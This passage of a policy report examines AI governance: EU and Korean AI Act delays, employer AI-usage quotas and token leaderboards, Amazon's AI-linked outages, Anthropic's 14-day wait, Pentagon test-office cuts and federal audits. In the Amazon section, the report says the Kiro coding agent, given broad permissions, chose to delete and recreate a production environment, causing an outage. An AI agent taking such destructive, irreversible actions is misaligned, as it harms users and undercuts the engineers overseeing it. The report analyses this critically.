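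In practice, the Korean arrangement may still favour adoption. If the 新浪网 report is right about procurement, companies can already benefit from the law's promotional provisions while breaches of its safety provisions go unpunished. In the earlier model of divided effort, this raises the reward for adoption and leaves companies to work on safety only out of conscience or concern for their reputation.

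The South Korean government does not appear to have published figures on how many companies label their output or have put safeguards around high-impact AI. The grace period makes such evidence scarcer, because a fine usually leads to a public decision and private guidance does not. 이 and 남 reported a view in the Korean industry that the EU's August rules would have little extra effect in South Korea, where companies were already subject to the Basic Act. This suggests that companies take the Korean duties seriously, but it does not show whether they comply.

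Researchers could check the labels on a sample of popular AI services shortly before and shortly after the government starts to impose fines. If the share with proper labels rose sharply, many companies had probably been waiting for the fines before complying.

### Comparison with administrative extensions

The two postponements differ from the 206 extensions that OMB granted to US agencies in 2024 in ways that do not all favour legislation.

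| | US extensions | EU delay | Korean grace period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided | OMB, for particular tools | Parliament and member states, for all companies | The government |
| Time taken | At most about seven weeks from the last date for requests | 250 days | Unclear |
| What the public can see | Which tools had requests, and the total granted | The proposal, the votes and the final text | The general policy |
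| Who could object beforehand | Nobody outside government had a formal role | Elected members, governments, advisory bodies and those who answered consultations | Unclear |
| Conditions during the extra time | A plan to limit risks and reach compliance | None for the delayed duties | The duties still apply |
| Whether the duty survived | Until Vought replaced the memo | Yes, except for systems already on the market | Yes, without fines for now |

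The European process was far more open than OMB's, and objectors won some changes, but the extra time it granted was much less precisely targeted. OMB granted extra time for particular tools, whereas the EU gave the same 16 months to companies that needed one more test and companies that had done nothing. Lawmakers could have asked companies for a short public plan in return, although even that might have burdened hundreds of small suppliers.

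### Repair or concession?

There is a good case that the EU was repairing an unworkable timetable. The standards were late, and companies had not caused the governments' delay in naming authorities. Lawmakers left the main high-risk requirements intact, let other parts of the Act start on time and added two bans. Writing for Parliament's research service, Fergurson and Sochacka (2026) say in *Plenary round-up* that the vote postponed parts of the Act "without impacting its core provisions". Raposo's disappointment also supports this view, since a critic of overregulation would presumably have been happier with a large concession to industry.

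The late standards explain only some of the delays. Standards mainly help the companies that build AI, while the duty to assess effects on fundamental rights falls on organisations that use it. A public body can work out whom a tool might harm without a technical standard for accuracy, though it might still want the official template, which the AI Office has to produce. The shortage of conformity assessment bodies is also a weak reason for much of the delay, because among stand-alone systems only biometric ones, such as face recognition, may need an outside assessment. Lawmakers could have kept the 2026 date for the duties that organisations were able to meet.

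The exemption for systems already on the market looks more like a concession than a response to late standards. Lawmakers could have delayed the start date but kept August 2026 as the cut-off for the exemption, so that tools launched during the delay would have had to comply when it ended. The Commission justified the weaker duty on staff knowledge mainly by the burden on companies, especially small ones, rather than by late standards.

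On balance, the delay was mostly a repair, and lawmakers attached some concessions to it. Whatever the motive, they set aside the safety requirement for hiring tools and other stand-alone systems launched since 2 August 2026 without the safeguards. The change is temporary if the maker later redesigns the tool, and perhaps permanent if not.

If the standards arrive in time and the duties start in December 2027, the case that the postponement was a repair will be stronger. A second postponement after the standards were ready would be strong evidence of a concession. A rush of launches in the autumn of 2027 would show that companies valued the exemption, and regulators could measure it by comparing the number of new systems in the months before and after the duties start.

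The first delay also makes a second one more likely, because companies now have a reason to doubt the new date. Suppose preparing costs a company *C*, missing a real deadline costs it *F*, and it thinks the chance of another delay is *p*. If it considers only these costs, it will wait when

*(1 − p)·F < C*

If *F* is three times *C*, the company waits if it thinks the chance of another delay is above two-thirds. This calculation somewhat overstates the appeal of waiting, since the company will probably have to do the work eventually. But if many companies reason this way, they will be unprepared in late 2027 and could then cite that as a reason to move the date again.

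## Employers that require their staff to use AI

A company can require its staff to use AI, or relax its AI safeguards, without a legislative vote or an entry in a public inventory. Outsiders learn about these decisions mostly from leaked memos, press reports and lawsuits. The requirement to use AI is usually clear, but the rules on data, review and security are much harder to find.

### From Shopify's memo to token rankings

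In late March 2025, Tobi Lütke, chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, sent his staff a memo titled "Reflexive AI usage is now a baseline expectation at Shopify". He soon published it because it was "in the process of being leaked". According to Fortune (2025), Lütke called effective use of AI "a fundamental expectation of everyone at Shopify". Teams that wanted more staff or resources first had to "demonstrate why they cannot get what they want done using AI".

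Tom's Hardware's *Shopify CEO* lists six rules in the memo. Besides the hiring rule and the general duty to use AI, which also applied to executives, Lütke required AI in the prototyping phase of every project. He also told staff to share what they learned and made AI use part of performance and peer reviews.

None of the six rules limits what data staff may enter into an AI tool or requires anyone to check its output. Shopify may cover these matters in other policies. Requiring AI for prototypes is also sensible, since mistakes there rarely reach customers. But under these rules an employee could get a worse review for using AI too little, while the rules set no penalty for using it carelessly.

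By 2026 some employers were counting how much their staff used AI, usually in *tokens*, the small pieces of text in which AI companies measure and bill the use of their models. *当Token成为绩效，员工被赶进新赛马场* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, reports that Meta's head of human resources, Janelle Gale, told staff that "AI-driven impact" would be a main focus of their 2026 reviews. It also reports that Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, praised an engineer who spent as much on tokens as he earned and produced five to ten times as much work.

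One Meta employee then built a ranking of the company's 85,000 staff by token use, with titles such as "Token Legend" for the leaders. It recorded more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. The top user used about 281 billion, which would cost about $1.4 million at a list price of $5 per million tokens, though Meta has not disclosed what it paid. The ranking closed two days after the press found out about it.

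Meta's management did not create that ranking, but 26 employees allege in a lawsuit that the company considered similar figures, including token use and AI activity, when it chose whom to dismiss in May 2026. It dismissed nearly 8,000 people, about a tenth of its workforce. The employees also allege that Meta kept counting while people were on medical or parental leave. If they are right, an employee who doubted that a tool was safe for some task had a strong reason to use it anyway.

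Huxiu also reports, second-hand, that some large Chinese companies expect engineers to pay for their own AI subscriptions, which cost up to 2,000 yuan a month. This could create a security problem, because employers have little control over company data that staff enter through personal accounts.

Meta has since planned to limit how much its employees spend on tokens, according to *From Token-Max to Outcome-Max* (2026), a paper on incentives for using AI. The paper presents the limit as a matter of cost. It proposes paying employees a share of the value of verified results and penalising them for defective work. In the earlier model of divided effort, this scheme would reward care as well as output, provided verification catches the defects that matter.

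### How staff meet a quota

The best evidence on usage targets comes from a large medical-device company in China. *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) draws on the text and time of every query that the company's employees sent to an internal AI assistant. The company opened the assistant to about 5,000 staff outside production in March 2025, but only 14.8% of them tried it in the first month. The chief executive's office then required everyone with access to send at least 200 queries a month. Employees who missed the target once received a formal warning, and those who missed it repeatedly were fined 200 yuan, about 2% of average monthly pay.

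The mandate got people to try the tool. Another 31.2% of employees first used it in April and 9.1% in May, so more than half had tried it within two months of the order.

Much of the use was for show. Among employees who used the assistant, 12% sent exactly 200 queries in a month and 95% sent at most 220. Activity rose sharply as the monthly deadline approached. The researchers used a language model to sort the queries by relevance to work and checked a sample against human judgements. They classed 31% of the queries as exact repeats, personal or off-task.

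In July headquarters halved the target because employees had complained that it took too much time, and had not looked at their queries. Some branches applied the new target at once, while others waited for clearer instructions and enforced the old one until December, so Gong and colleagues could compare the two groups. The lower target cut the average employee's use by 29 queries a month, or 30%, and repeated or off-task queries accounted for about 90% of the drop. Sales staff's monthly sales rose by 7%. The branches did not switch at random, so better-managed ones might have moved first, but sales had followed similar trends in both groups before the change.

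This study is about wasted time, not safety. Repeating a question to a chatbot does little harm, but a pointless task for a coding agent could do more if an engineer trying to raise a score gives the agent access to a live system. Inflated usage figures can also mislead managers into thinking that staff have learned where a tool fails, when they have only pasted the same question many times.

### Amazon's target and its outages

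Amazon launched Kiro, an AI coding tool, in July 2025. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported, in an article subtitled *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’*, that the company had set an 80% target for developers' use of AI. According to AI Productivity, a website about AI tools, the target was for 80% of developers to use AI for coding at least once a week, and management tracked the rate closely. About 70% of Amazon's engineers had tried Kiro by January 2026. Some employees were sceptical because of the risk of errors.

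An individual developer could meet this target with one prompt a week, so the target itself did not push anyone to let AI change a live system, but the close tracking may have added pressure.

#### The December outage

In mid-December 2025 a tool that customers of Amazon's AWS cloud use to track their costs went down for 13 hours. Engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, make changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment", according to *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, a later Financial Times report. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that AI agents had caused at least two small but "entirely predictable" production outages in recent months.

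In a published rebuttal, Amazon called the December event a "brief service interruption" to one service in one of its 39 regions and said that no customer had contacted it about the problem. It blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI" and said the claim of a second AWS outage was "entirely false". Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but the engineer involved had "broader permissions than expected".

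The permissions explain why Kiro could delete the environment, but not why it did. Amazon is right that a person or an ordinary script with the same access could have done the same damage. But a company that wants most of its developers to use AI tools has more reason to check permissions first, because an agent can act on excessive access faster than a person would. Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to production systems only after the outage, so it had not broken this safety requirement in December.

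#### The March outages

In early March 2026, Amazon's shopping site had four highest-severity incidents within a week. One lasted six hours and kept customers from checking out or seeing prices. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the site's infrastructure, asked staff to attend the 10 March session of a weekly meeting that is normally optional.

Ars Technica (2026) reports that a briefing note for an Amazon meeting described a "trend of incidents" involving "Gen-AI assisted changes" among other factors. The note listed new uses of generative AI for which safeguards were "not yet fully established" as a contributing factor. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) adds that someone deleted the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting. The Financial Times had seen both versions.

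The newspaper also reported a new safety requirement that junior and mid-level engineers get a more senior engineer to sign off AI-assisted changes. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported that Amazon denied this. In a second rebuttal, Amazon denied having "introduced new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools". It said that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code.

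Amazon's account of that one incident is hard to follow. Amazon says the cause was "unrelated to AI", but also that an engineer followed "inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki". Perhaps it means that the error originated in the wiki and that Amazon's systems let a small mistake spread too far. Still, an engineer who opens an old wiki page may notice its date, which an AI summary of the page may not show.

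Amazon did tighten its procedures, at least temporarily. NDTV, citing Business Insider, reported a 90-day "code safety reset" across critical engineering systems. Treadwell told staff that temporary practices would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most important parts of the shopping site. These practices might explain the conflicting reports about sign-off. If Amazon tightened approval for all changes to critical systems, that would have covered AI-assisted changes, and Amazon could still deny having made a rule specifically for AI.

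| Subject | Established | Disputed or unknown |
|---|---|---|
| December outage | An engineer had too much access, and a cost-tracking service failed in one region | Whether Kiro's own choice was a cause |
| Second AWS outage | Nothing | Whether it happened |
| March outages | An engineer followed bad advice from an AI tool in one incident | Whether AI-assisted changes were part of a longer trend |
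| Extra review | Amazon required peer review for production access after December | Whether it required senior sign-off for AI-assisted changes in March |
| The 80% target | The Financial Times reported it from employees' accounts | Whether it contributed to any outage |

A count of AI-related outages would not show whether AI makes code changes riskier. If AI helps with 60% of code changes, and those changes are as likely as others to cause an outage, about 60% of outages caused by code changes will still involve AI. Amazon would have to compare the failure rates of AI-assisted changes and other changes of similar difficulty, and it does not appear to have published those figures.

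Other causes are possible. The Pragmatic Engineer, a software newsletter, suggested that less experienced engineers may have trusted AI output too much. Amazon had also cut about 30,000 corporate jobs between October and January, which may have left fewer people to review changes. Lukasz Olejnik, a cybersecurity consultant, told Rogelberg that he did not oppose using AI, only "speed for its own sake".

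#### Amazon changes its measures

Amazon also had trouble with its usage figures. According to Huxiu, it ranked staff by their activity on an AI platform, but shut the ranking down after employees soon found that they could climb it by running useless tasks. Human Resources Director's *Amazon’s failed AI token leaderboard shows risk of volume over value* (2026) presents the case as an example of the risk of putting the amount of AI use ahead of its value.

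On 27 October 2026 Amazon published new guidelines for its software engineers. According to EconoTimes' *Amazon Reorients AI Metrics Around Customer and Business Outcomes* (2026), token use and adoption rates can be useful signals, but making them targets may add cost or complexity, and managers should instead look at results for customers, the business and the team. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing*, reported that engineers should embrace AI but recognise when it does not help. "Tokenmaxxing" is slang for using as many tokens as possible to look productive.

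Amazon was still "certain" that AI would be "at the center of software engineering practice", according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon tells engineers to stop ‘tokenmaxxing’ to look productive*. The guidelines are hard to reconcile with an 80% adoption target, but it is unclear whether Amazon has formally dropped the target. Measuring results should give managers more reason to care about outages, at least those that customers notice. It may do less to make them address risks that have not yet caused trouble, such as an engineer with too much access.

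### Staff who break their employer's AI rules

Published rules on data and review protect a company only if its staff follow them. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for the University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG between November 2024 and January 2025. More than 32,000 of them were workers, according to Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events* page.

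Some 58% of employees said they intentionally used AI at work, and a third used it weekly or daily. Nearly half admitted using it in ways that broke company policy, including by uploading sensitive information to public tools such as ChatGPT, according to TechInformed. According to the study's press release, printed in The New Times, 66% relied on AI output without checking its accuracy and 56% had made mistakes in their work because of AI.

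The figure of nearly half may refer only to workers who use AI, in which case it amounts to at most 29% of all workers. It also counts minor and serious violations together. If an employer bans ChatGPT, asking it for a synonym breaks the policy, and so does pasting in a customer's medical records. But the true rate could be higher, because people may be reluctant to admit misconduct even in a survey.

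The survey ended two months before Lütke's memo, so it cannot show that the mandates of 2025 and 2026 led to more rule-breaking. Gong and colleagues come closest to measuring the effect of pressure, but they link a mandate to padding a quota. They did not examine whether employees leaked data or skipped checks.

Pressure to use AI could make staff more or less likely to paste company records into public tools such as ChatGPT. An employee with a quota and no suitable approved tool may turn to a public one. But a company that requires AI use often supplies the tool, as the medical-device company did, and staff with a good internal assistant have less reason to use a public one.

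An employer could find out which effect is larger by changing its usage target in some branches before others and comparing how often staff uploaded restricted data or deployed unreviewed code under each target. Researchers could also survey workers and compare rates of rule-breaking between those whose employers set a usage target and those whose employers don't. This evidence would be weaker, because companies that set targets may differ from the others in other ways.

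### Anthropic's 14-day wait

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic adopted a minimum wait of 14 days before some of its staff can use a new frontier model to help build that model's successors. The Pentagon's 30-day rule, by contrast, sets a maximum delay before new models reach users.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants to slow *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI models help to build better models, which then do the same. Anthropic has a good deal to lose by slowing down. METR, a non-profit that assesses AI models, found that the company's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

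*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a similar rule for legislation. The waiting period would start at perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could lengthen it substantially. During that time, a company could not use a model with significantly greater capabilities "to enhance the capabilities of future frontier AI models". Anthropic's own wait is an experiment and much shorter, though Amodei said the company may lengthen it. The Straits Times attributed the gap to pressure from investors and rivals, which all AI companies face.

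The rule restricts only one use of a new model. It does not stop researchers from using the model straight away to test its safety or look for security flaws, which is sensible because that work should happen early. But safety research can be hard to separate from research that makes models more capable. A tool that finds bugs in training code could do both for the next model, and Anthropic has to decide how to classify it.

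Anthropic also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its *weights*, the numbers someone would take if they stole the model. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. The company moved staff to security and monitoring and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It will wait longer if it is not satisfied by January.

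In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives the following highly uncertain median estimates of the delays these measures would achieve.

| Measure | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout the period of rapid AI progress | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
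| 60- to 90-day wait, from January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

He expected the six-week training delay to postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although he thought his model slightly underestimated the effect. The company's other research continues during the delay, so its staff can presumably apply what they learn when training starts.

How much work a company loses by waiting for a new model depends more on how much the model would speed up the work than on the length of the wait. If a new model speeds up research by 20%, a company that waits 14 days loses 14 × 0.2 = 2.8 days of work at the old pace. If the model doubles the speed of research, the company loses 14 days of work. A fixed wait therefore slows a company most when its models are improving fastest, which is when Amodei thinks a limit is most necessary.

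Two or three days is a poor measure of the training delay, because Anthropic mainly wanted time for security and alignment work. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland welcomed the waiting period as practice in slowing down but wanted a longer one. He favours pausing AI research altogether while governments negotiate an international slowdown, which Amodei considers neither feasible nor desirable.

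## Checks from outside the adopting organisation

Anthropic set its own 14-day wait and can change it. In US civilian agencies, the Chief AI Officers who grant waivers and the managers who accept a tool's risks work for the agency that wants to use it. Independent testers, auditors, courts and legislatures have less to gain from a launch. Testers can find a fault before anyone relies on a system, but auditors and courts usually get involved afterwards.

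### The Pentagon's testing office

Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, after M16 rifles malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun failed tests, according to a letter from two Democratic lawmakers published by Senator Warren's office (2026). The office is part of the Pentagon, but its director reports directly to the defence secretary and Congress. The President nominates the director and the Senate confirms the choice, according to MeriTalk.

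The armed services do most of their own testing, and the office checks that they design each test properly, carry it out as planned and draw conclusions that the data support. William LaPlante, who ran Pentagon acquisition under President Biden, called the office "the hammer" because it tells Congress when a service has tested badly (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*, 2025). Much of its power therefore depends on people reading its reports.

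On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational testing office to shrink to 30 civilian and 15 military posts. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) says an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the deployment of the best systems. Hegseth also ordered all contractor support to end within seven days and expected to save more than $300 million a year. Congress had given the office about $350 million for that year, according to Global Defence Technology.

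GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a review of the cuts, lists the authorised civilian posts by unit.

| Unit | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

Other counts of the staff before the cut differ. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) gives 126 authorised civilian posts, while Military Times (2025) counted 82 civilians among 94 staff. Hegseth removed between 63% and 76% of the civilians, depending on the count. He also ended the work of an estimated 100 to 200 contract staff, many of whom specialised in designing tests and analysing results.

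The office oversaw 265 weapons programmes in the 2024 fiscal year and 173 in 2025. Some left the list because their testing had finished or the Pentagon had cancelled them, so the cuts do not explain the whole drop. Based on the totals in the table, the number of programmes per civilian post rose from about 3.0 to 5.8 in June 2025. With 45 posts, it was still 3.8. The remaining staff told GAO they had to cover more programmes, or unfamiliar types of warfare. They also lost access to test data for about two months because a contractor managed it.

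GAO concluded that troops were now more likely to receive weapons with undocumented problems, but it did not report a case of this happening. Such cases would be hard to find because the office that would normally document them lost its staff.

#### The effect on AI testing

The evidence about AI is indirect. In December 2024 the office issued *DoD Manual 5000.101* (Department of Defense, 2024), which sets out procedures for testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems in realistic conditions. The reorganisation eliminated the office's directorate for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies, which had sponsored research on such testing, including *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation for AI/ML, Autonomous, and Evolving Systems* (Freeman and Kerr, 2024). Fewer people are left to check that the services follow the manual or to improve the testing methods as AI changes.

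Hegseth's focus on "non-statutory" work made AI research vulnerable to cuts. Greg Zacharias, a former chief scientist of the office, acknowledged that it performed many tasks the law did not list, such as promoting new testing technologies. But the law dates from 1983 and could hardly have listed the preparation needed to test a language model, so an office that did only what the law listed would be least prepared for the newest systems.

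DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) calls for "significant and sustained investments" in test facilities that can handle AI and other new technologies. The office's acting director, Carroll Quade, whom Hegseth appointed in the May 2025 memo, also promised to support faster fielding and to remove duplicated testing.

Hegseth defended his wider reforms in November 2025 by saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." Buying a system before every question about it is answered can make sense if troops would otherwise have nothing. However, operational tests measure whether a system works in combat conditions, which is a large part of operational risk. With fewer testers, the department is less able to tell whether that risk has fallen.

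#### What the statute protected

Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board cannot waive a test that Congress requires, but the military services may be able to avoid one by using the *middle tier of acquisition*, which skips some of the usual steps to develop and field equipment faster. Staff at the testing office worried that the services could use this route to avoid operational and live-fire tests. Congress gave the office $10.6 million in the 2024 fiscal year to oversee more of these programmes, but by February 2026 it oversaw only 15 of about 110. As with civilian reclassification, the test remains mandatory, but a programme can end up outside the group that has to take it.

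Congress responded to the cuts with section 904 of the defence act for 2026, which requires the defence secretary to request enough money for the director to carry out the office's legal duties. According to the letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, GAO's audit shows that the department is not meeting this requirement. The passage they quote requires "sufficient" funding without giving a figure, so the department can argue that a smaller office is enough. In a statement accompanying a spending law, Congress also asked the office to report within 60 days on how the reorganisation had affected testing. By May 2026 the office had missed that deadline.

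By 31 July 2026, all the office's unclassified annual reports had also disappeared from its website, according to the letter. Terrill (2026), in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, reported at the end of August that lawmakers wanted Hegseth to explain why. The law quoted in the letter requires an unclassified version for Congress, so the department might comply without publishing it online. Journalists and outside engineers would still lose a source that had helped them press the services to fix faults.

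### Auditors inside and outside the agencies

Inspectors general work inside departments but investigate independently of the offices that run the programmes. GAO works for Congress. Both can examine records and interview staff, which lets them find problems that do not appear in an agency's public inventory, but neither can switch off a tool.

#### Agriculture and Veterans Affairs

The Department of Agriculture's inspector general said the department had prioritised AI implementation over cybersecurity and governance controls, according to MeriTalk. This is the clearest case of an auditor stating which demand an agency put first. The inspector general's report, *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* (2026), came out on 12 May, less than six weeks after the deadline for safeguards on high-impact AI. The department had missed that deadline and had not written its required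 policy on generative AI.

ExecutiveGov reported that 73 of the 82 AI uses the auditors identified had no authorisation to operate, which the department requires for all its IT systems. Those 73 were also missing from the department's cybersecurity tracking system. A tool without authorisation may still be secure, but security staff cannot properly monitor a system that is missing from their records.

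Auditors at the VA found a gap in the classification itself. The department had given clinical staff two general-purpose chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. Thousands of health staff were using them, but the department could not measure how much of that use involved patient care, according to TechTarget. If a doctor asked one of the tools to summarise a patient's history, an omission in the summary might influence the diagnosis.

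The VA had not classed either tool as high-impact (Nextgov's *VA's AI chatbots not designated high-impact, despite clinical use, watchdog says* (2026)), so neither was among the 90 high-impact uses for which it had reported on every safeguard in April. The department could have reported accurately on all 90 and still left these two tools without the required checks. FedScoop reported that the VA had provided the tools without proper safeguards while following the administration's push to reduce oversight.

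VA OIG's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) records that the inspector general began work on 14 October 2025 and warned the VA about a risk to patients on 15 January 2026. The full report followed on 11 June and recommended that the VA review its oversight of the tools, evaluate them as high-impact and add AI risks to its existing patient safety programmes. The VA accepted the first recommendation "in principle" and agreed with the other two.

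#### The Pentagon's responsible AI staff

GAO's October 2026 report *Artificial Intelligence* examined Responsible AI, the Pentagon's programme for making AI safe and trustworthy. The programme belongs to the Chief Digital and AI Office, which also reports on how quickly the pace-setting projects deploy AI. Officials said the office's Responsible AI Division was responsible for both building trust through testing and monitoring and "streamlining policy/regulatory barriers".

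*Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) also reported that the office had filled three of its ten authorised Responsible AI posts by February 2026. The council that coordinates this work across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). Officials blamed other priorities, including a toolkit for generative AI. During the gap, the Air Force was setting up its own oversight and struggled to learn what other parts of the department were doing.

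The Pentagon had planned 64 tasks to put its principles into practice, and 29 were still incomplete in April 2026. GAO recommended that the Pentagon give the council a written charter and deal with the staff shortage. The Pentagon accepted both recommendations, but its officials had told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a restructuring.

#### How often agencies act on recommendations

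In December 2023, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies about AI duties they had not carried out. By July 2025, agencies had implemented four of them, or 11%, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The VA implemented a much larger share of GAO's recommendations on disability compensation.

| Subject of the 35 recommendations | Number | Implemented |
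|---|---|---|
| Complete and correct the AI inventory | 15 | 0 |
| Bring each AI tool into line with the 2020 order, or retire it | 10 | 0 |
| Plan how to regulate AI used by others | 4 | 1 |
| Government-wide guidance, staffing and coordination | 6 | 3 |

None of the four completed recommendations required an agency to test or stop a particular tool. Two concerned the government's programmes for rotating staff between agencies. Another was that OMB publish a roadmap of its AI policies. GAO decided in July 2024 that President Biden's executive order on AI had met this recommendation, but President Trump rescinded the order six months later. GAO still counted the recommendation as implemented in July 2025.

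The low total may understate what agencies did, because most of the notes on individual recommendations date from 2024, before agencies published fuller inventories, and an agency can make progress without satisfying GAO. But OMB's officials declined to meet GAO for its 2025 review, and little happened as a result, except that GAO was able to publish the refusal.

An agency's agreement with an audit is weak evidence that it will put a safeguard in place. In May, the Department of Agriculture's inspector general accepted the department's plans for responding to all of the audit's four recommendations. This meant the inspector general found the plans adequate, but it didn't confirm that staff had carried them out. In early 2025, Homeland Security's inspector general praised the department's progress on AI but identified 20 areas for improvement, according to Nextgov's *DHS must do more to appropriately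 govern AI, watchdog finds* (2025). A few months later, ICE began using Mobile Fortify without a finished impact assessment.

### Courts and data protection bodies

Unlike an auditor, a court can order the government to stop an action, and it can do so quickly. Judge Rita Lin blocked some of the measures against Anthropic 17 days after the company sued. But that case was about an order to stop using AI. By protecting a supplier from the government, the court made it easier for civilian agencies to keep using Claude.

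People affected by a government tool are in a much weaker position to sue than Anthropic, which knew what the government had done and could show large losses. A claimant in the hypothetical benefits office might never learn that a model had moved other people ahead in the queue. Because Vought's memo gives the public no rights, the claimant would have to rely on other laws, such as those on privacy or discrimination. If the agency has not finished its impact assessment, the claimant will also have less evidence.

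Lawsuits normally begin after harm has occurred, although a judge can prevent further harm. Officials cannot waive a court order as they can a policy, but they can appeal it, and different courts may disagree, as they did about Anthropic.

Europe's data protection bodies acted earlier, giving their opinion on the changes to the AI Act before lawmakers voted. The opinion may have contributed to the stricter rule on sensitive data, but it had less force because lawmakers were free to ignore it.

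### What Congress could make permanent

In a 2025 review, GAO counted 94 current AI requirements with government-wide effects, from five laws, six executive orders and three guidance documents. The seven safeguards for high-impact AI still depend on one of those guidance documents, Vought's memo, which a later OMB director could replace.

Putting the safeguards into statute would prevent that, and a Chief AI Officer could then grant waivers only if Congress allowed them. Congress would need to specify what an agency must do when its testing is late. If the law ordered the agency to turn the tool off, a hospital might lose a useful warning system over a missing document. If it allowed unlimited extensions, the deadline would have little effect. A non-renewable extension like Young's is a possible compromise, especially if agencies had to publish their reasons for requesting it.

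The testing office's history shows the risk of relying on legal duties alone. Congress had protected the office by statute for more than 40 years, but Hegseth could still remove most of its staff in a few weeks. A law on AI safeguards could set a minimum budget for the people who check them, or require notice to Congress before an agency cuts their posts. But a minimum budget would not guarantee expertise, because an agency could fill the posts with people who had never tested AI.

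GAO made no formal recommendations in its review of the office but raised several questions for lawmakers, including whether to write middle-tier programmes into the office's legal duties. It also asked whether the law should let the director decide how many staff and what kinds of leaders the office needs. Before the cut, the office's senior civilian deputies had roughly the standing of a two-star general when dealing with the services. The reorganisation gave their duties to lower-ranking staff without supervisory powers, who may find it harder to challenge a general about a failed test.

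Congress also has to enforce its own instructions. Warren and Norcross gave Hegseth until 26 August 2026 to answer 26 sets of questions, including questions about what analysis justified the projected savings. As members of the minority party, they could request documents but could not by themselves compel the department to produce them.

### The case against outside checks

Outside reviews can be slow. The VA inspector general published its final report 240 days after starting its review. In that time, a military unit that replaced its model every 30 days could use eight models. GAO's audit of Responsible AI ran from September 2024 to October 2026, during which the Pentagon adopted a new AI strategy and moved the office under review to a different part of the department. Auditors can publish urgent findings before the final report, as the VA inspector general did after 93 days.

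The objection that outside checks duplicate work applies more strongly to testing than to auditing, because testing can delay a launch. Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, said the testing office added value but was "burdensome", and that scaling it back "might make some sense" after years of growth. He also thought its contractors had skills that were hard to find elsewhere in the Pentagon. His comments support narrowing the office's remit more than removing most of its experts.

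Whether a second test is worth doing depends on how much it differs from the first. Suppose a system has 100 serious faults and the service's own tests find 80. If outside testers find half of the remaining 20, only ten faults reach the troops. If they repeat the service's tests on the same data, they may find none of the 20 and delay the system for no benefit. Quade's plan to combine contractor, developmental and operational testing could save time by collecting data once. Outside testers would still need to choose some of the test conditions, because a contractor has little reason to look for situations where its product fails.

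The hardest objection to answer is that outside reviewers lack technical knowledge. The testing office reported that complex systems need testers with "deep and broad cutting-edge expertise", which judges and auditors will rarely have. Access can be as much of a problem as skill. The Air Force told GAO that it had too little information about the data and algorithms behind suppliers' proprietary models, and an outside reviewer would probably see even less.

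Outside bodies may also learn too late that an agency has AI that needs checking. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) found that suppliers sometimes introduced AI to agencies that had not specifically required it. An update to software that an agency already uses can add an AI feature without there being a new project for a tester to join.

But some useful checks need little specialist knowledge. Agriculture's auditors did not have to understand how a model worked to find that 73 tools lacked a security approval. At the VA, the basic problem was that doctors could use a chatbot for patient care but the department could not count how often they did.
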